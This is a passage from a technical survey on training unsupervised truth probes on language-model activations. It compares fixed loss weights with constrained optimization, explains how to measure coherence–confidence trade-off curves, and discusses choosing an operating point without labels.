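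Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for ordinary tuning even when it weakens a requirement. A developer who raises a cap on v from 0.1 to 0.2 has visibly loosened the requirement, and anyone can check whether the model meets the new cap.

### Entropy targets in Soft Actor-Critic

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a reinforcement learning method, meaning it learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. It trains a policy, which gives each possible action a probability, to maximize reward plus α times the policy's entropy. The entropy term is there because some randomness helps the policy explore. The weight α, called the temperature, works like a fixed penalty weight. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, α must also be ten times as large to keep the same balance. Rewards also grow as the policy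 improves, so a value of α that suits the start of training may not suit the end.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint. The policy maximizes reward while its average entropy stays at or above a target, and α becomes the multiplier:

α ← α − step size × (entropy − target)

The temperature rises when the policy is too certain and falls when it is too random. This constraint sets a minimum entropy, whereas a probe that hedges needs a maximum, but the mechanism is the same. Haarnoja and colleagues constrained the average entropy rather than fixing one value for every situation, so that the policy can be random where the best action is unclear and nearly certain where it is obvious.

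They set the target entropy to −1 nat for each dimension of the action, which gives −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities. An entropy of −1 nat is that of a uniform distribution over an interval 0.37 wide, and each dimension can vary over a range of 2.

They compared automatic tuning with a temperature tuned separately for each simulated task, using five random seeds. Automatic tuning worked well on every task, and they concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature. They did not claim that it earned more reward than the separately tuned temperatures. This comparison is fairer than those in the position paper because the fixed weight had been tuned for each task, and the constraint's benefit was avoiding that tuning.

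Avoiding a temperature sweep matters most when training is slow. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours in the real world, and a robotic hand to turn a valve from camera images in 20 hours. Each additional temperature in a sweep would require another run of about the same length.

SAC is also a case in which each entropy target should, in theory, have a matching weight (the temperature), because expected reward is linear in the policy's action probabilities and the entropy constraint is convex. Neural networks break the assumptions behind the convergence proof, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that the method still worked in practice. Its success therefore does not show that constraints would work as easily on a non-convex frontier, where plain multiplier updates oscillate.

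Modern versions of SAC usually use automatic tuning, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It adds that safety-critical control may need a more conservative entropy target, so the developer still has to choose it. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining entropy over a whole sequence of actions instead of keeping it near one preset value in every situation.

### Reconstruction limits in variational autoencoders

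A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. It has two losses: the reconstruction error and the KL term, which measures how far the codes depart from a fixed reference distribution. These losses conflict because good reconstruction requires informative codes, and the KL term rises as the codes carry more information. The standard objective adds the two losses, and a common variant multiplies the KL term by a fixed weight β.

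Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, instead minimize the KL term while capping the reconstruction error. They argue that developers can choose a tolerable error by looking at images, whereas β has no direct meaning. In a simulation, they found that reconstruction error changed abruptly at certain values of β, where the model began to merge neighboring groups of data points.

The GECO algorithm estimates the average error from small batches, so it smooths the estimate with a moving average that keeps 99% of its previous value at each step. In a typical run, the reconstruction constraint dominated for about the first 10,000 steps. After the model met the constraint, training made the codes more compact while keeping the error within the limit.

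Rezende and Viola trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the plain sum of the losses. They then trained the same model with GECO, capping the reconstruction error at the first model's final value. The constrained model reached the same error with a lower KL term, so the plain sum had stopped short of the Pareto frontier. This suggests that the order in which GECO optimized the losses helped training.

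Another measure is the gap between the distribution of codes for the whole dataset and the reference distribution. A large gap leaves regions of codes that the model never learned to turn into images. GECO reduced this gap from 725.2 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 182.5 to 10.3 on a colored version of the handwritten digits. These results are less conclusive than the matched comparison because Rezende and Viola describe the constrained models' reconstructions only as acceptable. They also used the plain sum with a weight of 1 as the baseline and did not sweep fixed values of β on these datasets.

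Later papers differ on how much easier a constraint is to use than a tuned weight. *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) supports the original argument that a limit on image quality is more tangible than a weight on the codes. But *Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (2021) set the threshold by hand, at −61,000 for one dataset and −4,500 for another, and did not need GECO for a third. These thresholds are on a likelihood score, probably summed over pixels, so they don't transfer between datasets any better than a weight does. The paper also kept the multiplier at or above 1, so training never fully ignores reconstruction, even when the model easily meets the threshold.

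*Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) raises a different objection. The plain sum is useful partly because it gives a lower bound on how probable the model makes the data. When the multiplier changes, the objective is guaranteed to equal that bound only while the multiplier is 1, and to be a scaled version of it only while the multiplier is below 1.

### Language-model post-training

In post-training, developers adjust a language model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. If they use reinforcement learning, they must also manage entropy, which here means the uncertainty in the model's choice of each next piece of text.

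In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), researchers added an entropy bonus with a constant coefficient. Entropy was stable early in training but fluctuated sharply after step 200, while performance stopped improving. They therefore adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it when entropy was below a lower limit, lowering it when entropy was above an upper limit, and leaving it unchanged in between. They note that a constant coefficient is often enough in robotics and games.

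*EntroPIC* (2025) holds entropy at a target during long training runs using proportional-integral control, which is closely related to the damped multiplier. It is the closest existing method to constraining a confidence loss in a language model, but it has no coherence loss, and the developer must still choose the target entropy.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies while a constraint limited its harmfulness score. The multiplier on this constraint rose while the score was above the threshold and fell once it dropped below. Training took only 20 steps, but it started from a model already trained with a fixed weight of 2. The researchers set the threshold at 1.495 because that value gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing a threshold this way takes much the same work as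 tuning a weight.

Multipliers can also fail to have their intended effect because of how training processes rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this division distorts the multipliers if developers combine the reward and the constraint penalties before normalizing.

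For example, suppose that 8 of 16 sampled answers are correct and one of the 16 breaks a rule. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for rule-breaking. With equal multipliers, combining the terms before normalizing gives the rule about half as much influence as correctness. Changing one multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, which rescales every other term.

Girgis and colleagues instead standardize the reward and each penalty separately, then apply the multipliers. They tested this on a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged, with a limit of 1% on each kind of violation. Training was more stable than with combined rewards. They also report better adherence to constraints, with equal or better task performance, on an autonomous-driving benchmark and a mathematics task. The grid-world experiment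 compares two ways of applying multipliers, so it gives little evidence about how a tuned fixed weight would have performed.

By contrast, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier of an earlier method, Safe RLHF, with a fixed weight on the amount by which a reply exceeds the permitted cost. Unlike the weighted sums discussed so far, this penalty is zero as long as the model stays within the limit.

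The library question without signal shows why the difference matters. Suppose the developer minimizes entropy plus λ × max(0, v − 0.1). Below the cap there is no penalty, so the lowest total is at v = 0.1, where the entropy is 0.993. Above the cap the total is concave, so its minimum is at either v = 0.1 or v = 1. The total at v = 1 is 0.9λ, so any fixed λ above 1.10 makes v = 0.1 the best solution, which no fixed weight on v itself can do. The developer still has to choose a threshold, and gradient descent can get stuck if it starts near contradiction. With λ = 2, it moves to v = 1 from any starting point above v = 0.88. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties of this kind from their criticism.

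Fixed weights also have theoretical support in post-training. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) considers a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's replies may depart from a target mix. It proves that for each such limit, some penalty weight gives the same unique solution, provided the limit is tight enough to affect the solution but still allows some departure from the target. Conversely, every positive weight gives the best solution for the level of departure it produces. The proof treats the model's reply probabilities as freely adjustable, which makes the problem convex, so the result may not hold for a network with limited capacity. The weight that matches a given limit is also unknown in advance.

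### The case for tuned weights

The strongest evidence for weighted sums comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Many methods adjust the task weights or gradients automatically and reportedly improve on fixed weights. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with thoroughly tuned fixed weights.

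In one set of experiments, a single model translated English into both French and Chinese. The researchers set the weights by changing the share of training examples from each language. They tried nine shares with six learning rates each, for 54 models per frontier. They used a small model so that the languages would compete for capacity. Every automatic method landed on the frontier traced by fixed weights. In most runs the automatic weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

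Fixed weights did better still when Romanian, which had far fewer training examples, replaced Chinese. A weighting of roughly 30% to 70% gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the automatic methods stayed close to equal weights and did worse.

Xin and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in earlier papers came from poorly tuned baselines. Results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds. On CelebA, a face dataset with 40 attributes to predict, the average test error was 9.23 with fixed weights and 9.35 and 9.53 with two automatic methods. These differences are smaller than the spread in earlier papers, which had reported errors from 8.71 to 9.99 for fixed weights alone.

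Extra computation may also be better used on a larger model. Many automatic methods compute a separate gradient for each task, which slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A larger model trained with fixed weights at a similar speed improved the whole frontier.

These results do not directly test constraints, because none of the methods Xin and colleagues compared tries to meet a threshold. All their experiments also used labeled data, and they had to train dozens of models for each frontier, which they describe as computationally prohibitive. Their results do suggest that, for ordinary networks, non-convexity may be less of a problem in practice than it could be in theory. Hu and colleagues found unreachable outcomes on robot-arm tasks, but they used a network with only one shared unit.

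The warning about weak baselines also applies to evidence for constraints. In *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), learned multipliers gave a lower restoration loss early in training than fixed coefficients of 0 and 1. Testing only those two values is not tuning, and a value between them might have done as well. In the comparisons with fixed weights described here, only Haarnoja and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each task.

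Another objection to constraints is that some goals are preferences with no natural limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit these goals better, since a hard threshold would be stricter than the problem justifies. Incoherence is easier to treat as a requirement because probability theory gives the right value of v, which is zero. The right entropy, however, depends on how much the model knows, so a developer who caps entropy may force the model to give confident answers to questions it cannot answer.

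Constrained methods also have settings to tune. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that multipliers can oscillate or diverge, that damping adds more settings, and that a method that needs new settings for each problem will discourage developers. GECO's moving average would reduce the noise from small batches. In the earlier example of 32 questions per batch, it would cut the standard deviation of the mean v from about 0.05 to about 0.004 if the model is not changing. But the average responds slowly when the model does change, which could make oscillation worse.

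Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint in training and break it on new data, whether it was trained with constraints or penalties. The fine-tuning method in *Every Sample Counts* (2026) may be more prone to this problem because it constrains every training example, though it allows each one some slack, which it penalizes.

### A direct test on coherence and confidence

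None of these papers compares a weighted sum with a constraint for balancing a coherence loss and a confidence loss. Researchers could do so with CCS probes, which take little compute to train. Incoherence can be measured without labels, so both approaches could aim for the same target, such as a mean v of 0.1 on the training pairs. Both would get the same number of training runs for tuning. The weighted sum would use them to choose a weight, and the constrained method would use them to choose a step size and damping strength.

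The main test would be whether the chosen settings still work on a different mix of questions. Researchers could build datasets in which a known share of the questions concern invented people and places, about which the model has no information. They would tune each method with that share at 50% and then apply it unchanged at 20% and 80%. For the CCS losses, the idealized calculation for a shared credence gives these predictions:

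| Share without signal | Mean v, weight of 1 | v on each such question | Mean v, cap of 0.1 on the mean | v on each such question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

The weight should keep incoherence constant on each question without signal, while the cap should keep average incoherence constant. A third group of probes, with incoherence capped at 0.2 on each question, would test whether a constraint can also keep it constant on each question.

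Researchers should then repeat the comparison with entropy in place of min(p, q)². In theory, fixed weights will now produce either hedging or contradiction on questions without signal, while a damped cap on each question can hold v at 0.2. If a tuned weight also gives intermediate credences, the non-convexity in the one-question calculation matters less in real probes.

Each setting would need at least ten random seeds. If one run in four collapses, as in Dragonevskiy's experiment at 7 billion parameters, ten runs would all avoid collapse about 6% of the time. Researchers would measure v and entropy on new pairs and use labels only to check accuracy after all training had finished. They should also include a probe whose softmax layer guarantees coherent credences. If that probe is just as accurate, contrast pairs need neither a coherence weight nor a multiplier, and the comparison should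 move to larger groups of related statements, where coherence is harder to build in.

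## How is the trade-off curve measured?

A trade-off curve shows how much incoherence comes with a gain in confidence. To draw one, a researcher chooses a measure for each axis, trains probes or models at a range of weights or thresholds, tests them on new questions, and removes every outcome for which another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Each step can distort the curve, and without labels researchers can't use accuracy to detect the distortion.

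### Incoherence as a linear program

For a contrast pair, v is enough. For a larger group of related statements, the measure must cover every rule linking them, as the bettor's guaranteed profit does. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows how to calculate this profit using only the model's credences and the logical relations among the statements.

The researcher lists the most detailed outcomes that the statements can distinguish. Let M_ij be 1 if statement i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false, and let p_i be the model's credence in statement i. The bettor places a stake b_i on each statement, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The profit in outcome j is

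Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i)

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the smallest profit across all outcomes, subject to |b_1| + … + |b_n| ≤ 1. Without this cap on the total stake, the bettor could double any sure profit by doubling the bets. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when there are few outcomes.

Andrews and Sarkar work through one unusually incoherent set of forecasts. A model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a credence of 0.4000 to a small fall (between −1 and 0), 0.3833 to a small rise (between 0 and 1), and 0.8167 to a small move (between −1 and 1). The credence in a small move should equal the sum of the other two, which is only 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise, and sells a third of a ticket on the small move. The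 sale brings in 0.2722 and the purchases cost 0.2611.

| Outcome | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Kept from the ticket prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Small rise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Any larger move | 0 | 0 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |

The profit again equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which are reached by raising the credences in the fall and the rise by 0.0111 each and lowering the credence in the small move by 0.0111.

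For a contrast pair, the best stakes are one half on each statement, which gives the profit of v/2.

Adding a statement to a group can raise the profit but never lower it, so every model on a curve must answer the same statements. Groups must also be small, because twenty unrelated statements have more than a million possible outcomes.

### Averages that hide incoherence

The curve needs one incoherence score per model, and the averaging method can hide most of the incoherence. Dragonevskiy pooled several kinds of test and took the median profit, which was 0.0001 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of these tests are easy for an overconfident model. A model that gives every statement a credence of 1 passes the paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity tests and fails only the negation tests.

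Dragonevskiy then broke down the negation and paraphrase tests by subject:

| Subject of the statements | Median profit, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.000 |
| Who is older | 0.000 |
| Which mountain is higher | 0.428 |
| Which river is longer | 0.482 |

Each median comes from roughly 40 to 100 groups of statements. The largest possible profit on a pair is 0.5, so the model contradicted itself almost completely about mountains and rivers. A researcher should therefore report the mean and the worst subjects alongside the median.

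Errors in reading the credences can also look like incoherence. Dragonevskiy read them from the probabilities of the first token of each answer, and this failed silently three times. In one case, a Cyrillic letter that labeled an answer option was also the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. Comparing credences across question formats caught all three failures, while a filter that dropped questions with little probability on the listed answers caught none.

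### Incoherence in recent models

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date in a paper published in September 2026. The 14 events are all the groupings of four return ranges, except the empty one and the one containing all four. Each question went to a separate session, as questions from different users would.

Average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Profit distinguished the models much better, since 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed reliably in profit and only 32 did in Brier score.

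Even the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 combinations and at least 0.01 on six. These profits are too large to come from rounding, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.00005.

The measurements also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one query, its incoherence nearly vanished. When the query included an irrelevant personal note, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, incoherence usually rose, in some cases about tenfold. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because all five were identical 95% of the time. Every point on a trade-off curve should therefore come from the same prompts, or the curve will partly reflect differences in wording.

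These results cover only stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that other prompts might change the ranking of models. But the method works where accuracy is unavailable. They also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, and measured average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Informativeness without labels

The other axis can show Dragonevskiy's informativeness score, 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), averaged over all statements. For a yes/no credence, this score is 1 minus the entropy in bits, so plotting mean entropy instead gives the same curve flipped along that axis.

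The score needs adjusting for larger groups. A forecaster who knows nothing about four return ranges should give each a credence of 0.25, but each of these credences scores 0.19 instead of 0. A better measure is the entropy of the whole forecast divided by its maximum, which is 2 bits here. Answering 0.5 to everything is also no longer safe, because the credences in the four ranges would add up to 2 instead of 1. A model that did so for all 14 events would allow a profit of 0.25, more than the average for any of the 15 models.

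Informativeness doesn't measure accuracy, because swapping p for 1 − p leaves the score unchanged. A model that is certain the library is open scores the same as one that is certain it is closed. A high score is a bad sign on questions no one could answer, such as the opening hours of an invented library.

Dragonevskiy's measurements of three Qwen2.5 models show why one axis is not enough:

| Model | Median profit within one format | Informativeness |
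|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | about 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | close to 1 on almost every test |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | close to 1 on almost every test |

The tests included statements about fictional people and places, so the larger models' near-certainty can't all come from knowledge.

Plotting both axes doesn't fully solve this problem, because the 7-billion-parameter model appears close to the ideal corner. The remedy is to measure informativeness separately on real and invented subjects. For SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real subjects than on invented ones. This check requires a list of which subjects are invented, but no correct answers.

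A researcher must also decide whether to score the confidence of the separate credences or of the final prediction. If a probe assigns credence 0 to both "open" (p) and "not open" (q), each credence scores 1, but the final prediction, the average of p and 1 − q, is 0.5 and scores 0. The curve should use the separate credences, because the losses act on them. Scoring the final predictions as well shows whether the extra confidence in the credences makes them more confident too, which it never does on a question without signal.

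### Sweeping weights and sweeping thresholds

A training run with one fixed weight or one fixed threshold gives one point on the curve. The table shows eight runs of each kind of sweep for CCS losses on questions without signal. For these questions, v = w/(4 + w). The last column gives the v that a cap on incoherence produces if training meets the cap exactly.

| Run | Evenly spaced weight | v | Doubling weight | v | v with an evenly spaced cap |
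|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.83 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.86 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 28 | 0.88 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.89 | 32 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Evenly spaced weights crowd the points at one end of the curve, while doubling the weight each time spreads them fairly well. With caps, the researcher can put the points exactly where they want them, but must also find a step size and damping strength that let training meet each cap.

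Caps can waste runs too. If only half of the questions lack signal, mean v can't exceed 0.5, so the four runs with caps of 0.5 and above all end at the same point. Training once on each loss alone before the sweep helps find the two ends of the curve.

*Refining fast simulation using machine learning* (2023) uses a threshold sweep in particle physics. It trains a network to correct simulated jets, which are sprays of particles, balancing a loss for the overall distribution of jets against a loss for individual jets. The researchers trained with several caps on the individual-jet loss, plotted the two losses against each other over each run, and observed a convex frontier. Training on the distribution loss alone improved both losses but gave no control over where on the frontier the run ended.

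Each setting needs several random seeds. Ten seeds at eight settings means 80 runs, which takes little compute for CCS probes but a lot for language models. The plot should show every run, because an average can describe a probe that no run produced. If five runs produce probes that hedge completely (v = 0, entropy 1) and five produce probes that contradict themselves completely (v = 1, entropy 0), the average is v = 0.5 with an entropy of 0.5. That point would lie on the straight frontier for averages and look like a successful compromise.

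The final step is to remove dominated points. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Removing points run by run favors collapsed runs whose credences are extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. These runs have almost no incoherence and almost maximal informativeness, so they dominate every run that has not collapsed. It is safer to compare the settings by their median results and check informativeness on invented subjects before removing any points.

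### What gaps in the curve mean

In a weight sweep, a non-convex stretch of the trade-off curve appears as a gap between two clusters of points, with a sudden jump from one to the other. Widely spaced weights can also leave a gap. To check for this, the researcher should add weights between the two on either side of the jump. If the gap fills in, the spacing caused it.

If the gap remains, a run with a damped threshold can test whether the frontier is non-convex there. Suppose the two clusters are at complete hedging (v = 0, entropy 1) and complete contradiction (v = 1, entropy 0). The line between them has an entropy of 0.8 at v = 0.2. If the threshold run gives v = 0.2 with an entropy of 0.97, it is above the line, as expected on a non-convex stretch. If its entropy is 0.7, it is below the line, and its total loss at a weight of 1 is 0.9, compared with 1 for both clusters. Weighted training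 should then have found a solution at least as good as the threshold run's, but it didn't.

Poor convergence can also imitate a non-convex stretch. For example, suppose three CCS runs on questions without signal should reach shared credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Run | Coherence loss | Confidence loss | Confidence loss on the line between the outer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credence of 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | |
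| Shared credence of 0.3, fully trained | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.115 |
| The same run, stopped early | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Shared credence of 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | |

The fully trained middle run lies below the line, as it should on a convex frontier. The same run stopped early lies above the line, which makes the frontier look non-convex there. Before concluding that it is, a researcher should train the suspect runs for longer, try a smaller learning rate, and start some of them from the neighboring solutions.

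### More points from fewer runs

*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen et al., 2019) divides the plane of two losses into wedges and searches for one solution in each. Each wedge surrounds an arrow from the ideal corner, and the arrows are evenly spaced by angle. Each run starts from random parameters and moves until its losses are inside its wedge. It then lowers both losses without leaving the wedge, until no direction allows this. On a test problem with a frontier that bulges away from the ideal corner, ten runs of this method gave widely spread solutions, while 100 runs with random weights could not cover the bulging part.

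Equal angles between arrows do not give equal steps in incoherence v. With five arrows and the CCS losses on questions without signal, the wedges divide the range of v from 0 to 1 at 0.18, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.53. Rescaling either loss would move these boundaries.

*Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (Mahapatra and Rajan, 2021) presents a method in which the user specifies a ratio instead of a wedge. The user gives each loss a preference number, and the method finds the frontier point where preference times loss is the same for every loss. If the two CCS losses have equal preferences, the solution on questions without signal is a shared credence of 1/3, where both losses are 1/9. If the coherence loss has four times the preference of the confidence loss, the shared credence is 0.4 and v is 0.2.

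To reach the required ratio, the method sometimes lets one loss rise in a controlled way, so it can move along the frontier from one solution to the next instead of restarting. Mahapatra and Rajan prove that the method converges under mild assumptions. However, the ratio is undefined when both losses are zero, as they can be when the model has signal on every question.

Loss-conditional training produces the whole curve with one model. In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed training on a distribution of weighted sums of losses instead of a single one. For each training example, the algorithm draws random loss weights, uses them to compute the loss, and feeds them to the network through a small conditioning network (Dosovitskiy, 2020, *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*). After training, the user can change the input weights, and the outputs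 change as if the model had been trained with those weights. One image-compression model trained this way covered a wide range of trade-offs between file size and quality.

*Multi-Rate VAE* applies a similar idea to variational autoencoders, using a network that maps the weight β to the parameters that suit it. *COS-DPO* (2024) applies it to language models by giving the model the weights as an input during fine-tuning on several kinds of preference data. For a coherence loss and a confidence loss, one such run could replace the eight settings in the sweep, although it would still need to be repeated with several seeds.

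The theory behind loss-conditional training assumes that the network is large enough to learn every trade-off at once. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, could not verify this assumption directly, but their curves agreed with those from separately trained models and took a tenth of the computation or less. The method also has the limits of weighted sums, so even a perfect conditional model would jump from hedging to contradiction wherever separately trained models do.

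### Drawing the curve on new questions

Low incoherence in training may not carry over, so a fair curve is measured on new questions, preferably with new wording and subjects. Dragonevskiy trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3.5-mini against Dutch books on one phrasing of negation. Dutch-book profit fell to 0.0000076 on that phrasing but was 0.0052 on a phrasing absent from training, which is far below the control group's 0.126 but several hundred times the profit on the training phrasing.

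The researcher needs a third set of questions if any choice depends on the second. In *Mind the Gap*, for example, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned a random forest, a standard classifier, for both precision and recall on a credit dataset. They chose the non-dominated settings on validation data, but some of these became dominated on test data.

Removing the settings that become dominated on the test data would make the method look better than it is, since a developer without that data might have chosen one of them. Feurer and colleagues therefore draw two frontiers on the test data. The optimistic frontier keeps the chosen settings that no other chosen setting dominates, and the pessimistic frontier keeps those that dominate no other chosen setting. They compare frontiers by hypervolume, the area of outcomes that a frontier dominates, where larger is better.

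| Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Optimistic test hypervolume | Pessimistic test hypervolume | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

The validation result improved with each larger search, but between 200 and 500 settings the pessimistic test result got worse and the gap tripled. The experiment used one small dataset and trained one model per setting, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

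Choosing the best seed at each setting causes the same bias. Suppose mean v at one setting averages 0.10 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of ten seeds will typically be about 0.07, and the lowest of three about 0.08. A curve drawn from the best seeds would then lie closer to the ideal corner than a developer who trains once should expect, and a method run with more seeds would look better than an equally good method run with fewer.

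Random differences between test sets can also move the curve. Taufiq and colleagues plotted accuracy against unfairness on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. They evaluated the same model on two random test sets, and one curve looked clearly worse than the other for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. They therefore draw confidence intervals around the curve. A method whose curve falls on the worse side of the intervals is probably suboptimal, while one whose curve falls inside them may look worse only by chance.

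One of their tools, Hoeffding's inequality, also works for v, which always lies between 0 and 1. With n independent test pairs, the measured mean is within

√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 0.05, this margin is 0.096 with 200 pairs, 0.043 with 1,000 and 0.014 with 10,000. With 200 pairs, a measured mean v of 0.10 is therefore compatible with almost anything from 0 to 0.2. If all 20 points on a curve must lie within their margins at once, the margin with 1,000 pairs grows from 0.043 to 0.058.

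The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but several pairs are about the same library and are not independent. Andrews and Sarkar handle a similar problem by resampling whole trading dates instead of single forecasts. Because v and entropy can be measured without labels, a researcher can reduce the margin by writing more questions, provided they have the same mix of subjects as the questions the system will face.

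## How can an operating point be chosen without labels?

After drawing the trade-off curve, a developer still has to choose a point on it. Without labels to show which point is most accurate, the developer has to choose using the credences alone. Several rules exist for this, mostly borrowed from other fields, and each assumes something about how the credences relate to the truth.

### Why the two losses cannot identify the truth

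*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any yes/no feature of the questions can bring the CCS loss to zero. This includes features that have nothing to do with the answers, such as whether a question has an even number of words. If h is 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the rest, setting p = h and q = 1 − h gives p + q − 1 = 0, so the coherence loss is zero. The smaller of p and q is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too.

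A second theorem covers the rest of the trade-off curve. Given any probe and any list of yes/no answers, we can make the probe match the list by replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q wherever its answer differs. For example, a probe that gives "open" 0.8 and "not open" 0.3 has v = 0.1 and predicts "open" with an average credence of 0.75. After the swap, the credences are 0.2 and 0.7 and the average credence in "open" is 0.25, but v is still 0.1. The symmetric confidence loss and the entropy don't change either. So for any point on the curve and any set of questions, there are probes at that point that give opposite answers to those questions.

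The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't prove that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. To test what training finds, the researchers took film reviews from IMDB, added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, and trained 50 CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla-70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. Accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance level (50%), and many probes predicted the random word perfectly. The predictions of two other unsupervised methods also followed the random word.

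In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character, Alice, who gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point. Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answers.

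### Tolerating incoherence up to the noise floor

One way to set a threshold is to ask how much incoherence the model would show through random variation alone. A developer can estimate this by putting the same statement to the model in two wordings. Here is a made-up example:

| Statement | Credence, first wording | Credence, second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is open on Sundays | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
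| The museum is open on Sundays | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| The pool is open on Sundays | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| The market is open on Sundays | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The average gap is 0.05, which also estimates the mean v that noise would cause. Suppose each credence is a steady value plus a random error. The gap between two wordings is then the difference between two errors, and if the steady values are coherent, p + q − 1 is the sum of two errors. When the errors are independent, equally large and symmetric around zero, their sum and difference have the same distribution. A perfectly coherent model with this much noise would therefore have a mean v of about 0.05, so the developer caps mean v there. A real estimate would need hundreds of statements.

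A cap on each question has to be looser. If the errors follow a bell curve, noise alone would push v above 0.05 on about 42% of questions, and 95% of questions would satisfy a cap of about 0.12.

The precedent is Morozov's discrepancy principle (1966), which comes from inverse problems. These involve recovering a cause from a noisy measurement of its effects, as in sharpening a blurred photograph. A sharpened image that matches the photograph exactly when blurred again has also fitted the photograph's noise, so Morozov's rule is to smooth the image until the mismatch is about as large as the noise. This requires knowing the noise level in advance.

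The rule suits constrained training, because it supplies the threshold directly, whereas a fixed weight would need retuning to reach it.

Repeating a question is a poor way to measure the noise. A probe receives identical activations each time, so the measured noise is zero, and in Andrews and Sarkar's tests GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95% of the time. Rewording the question gives a better estimate, but it misses errors that both wordings share.

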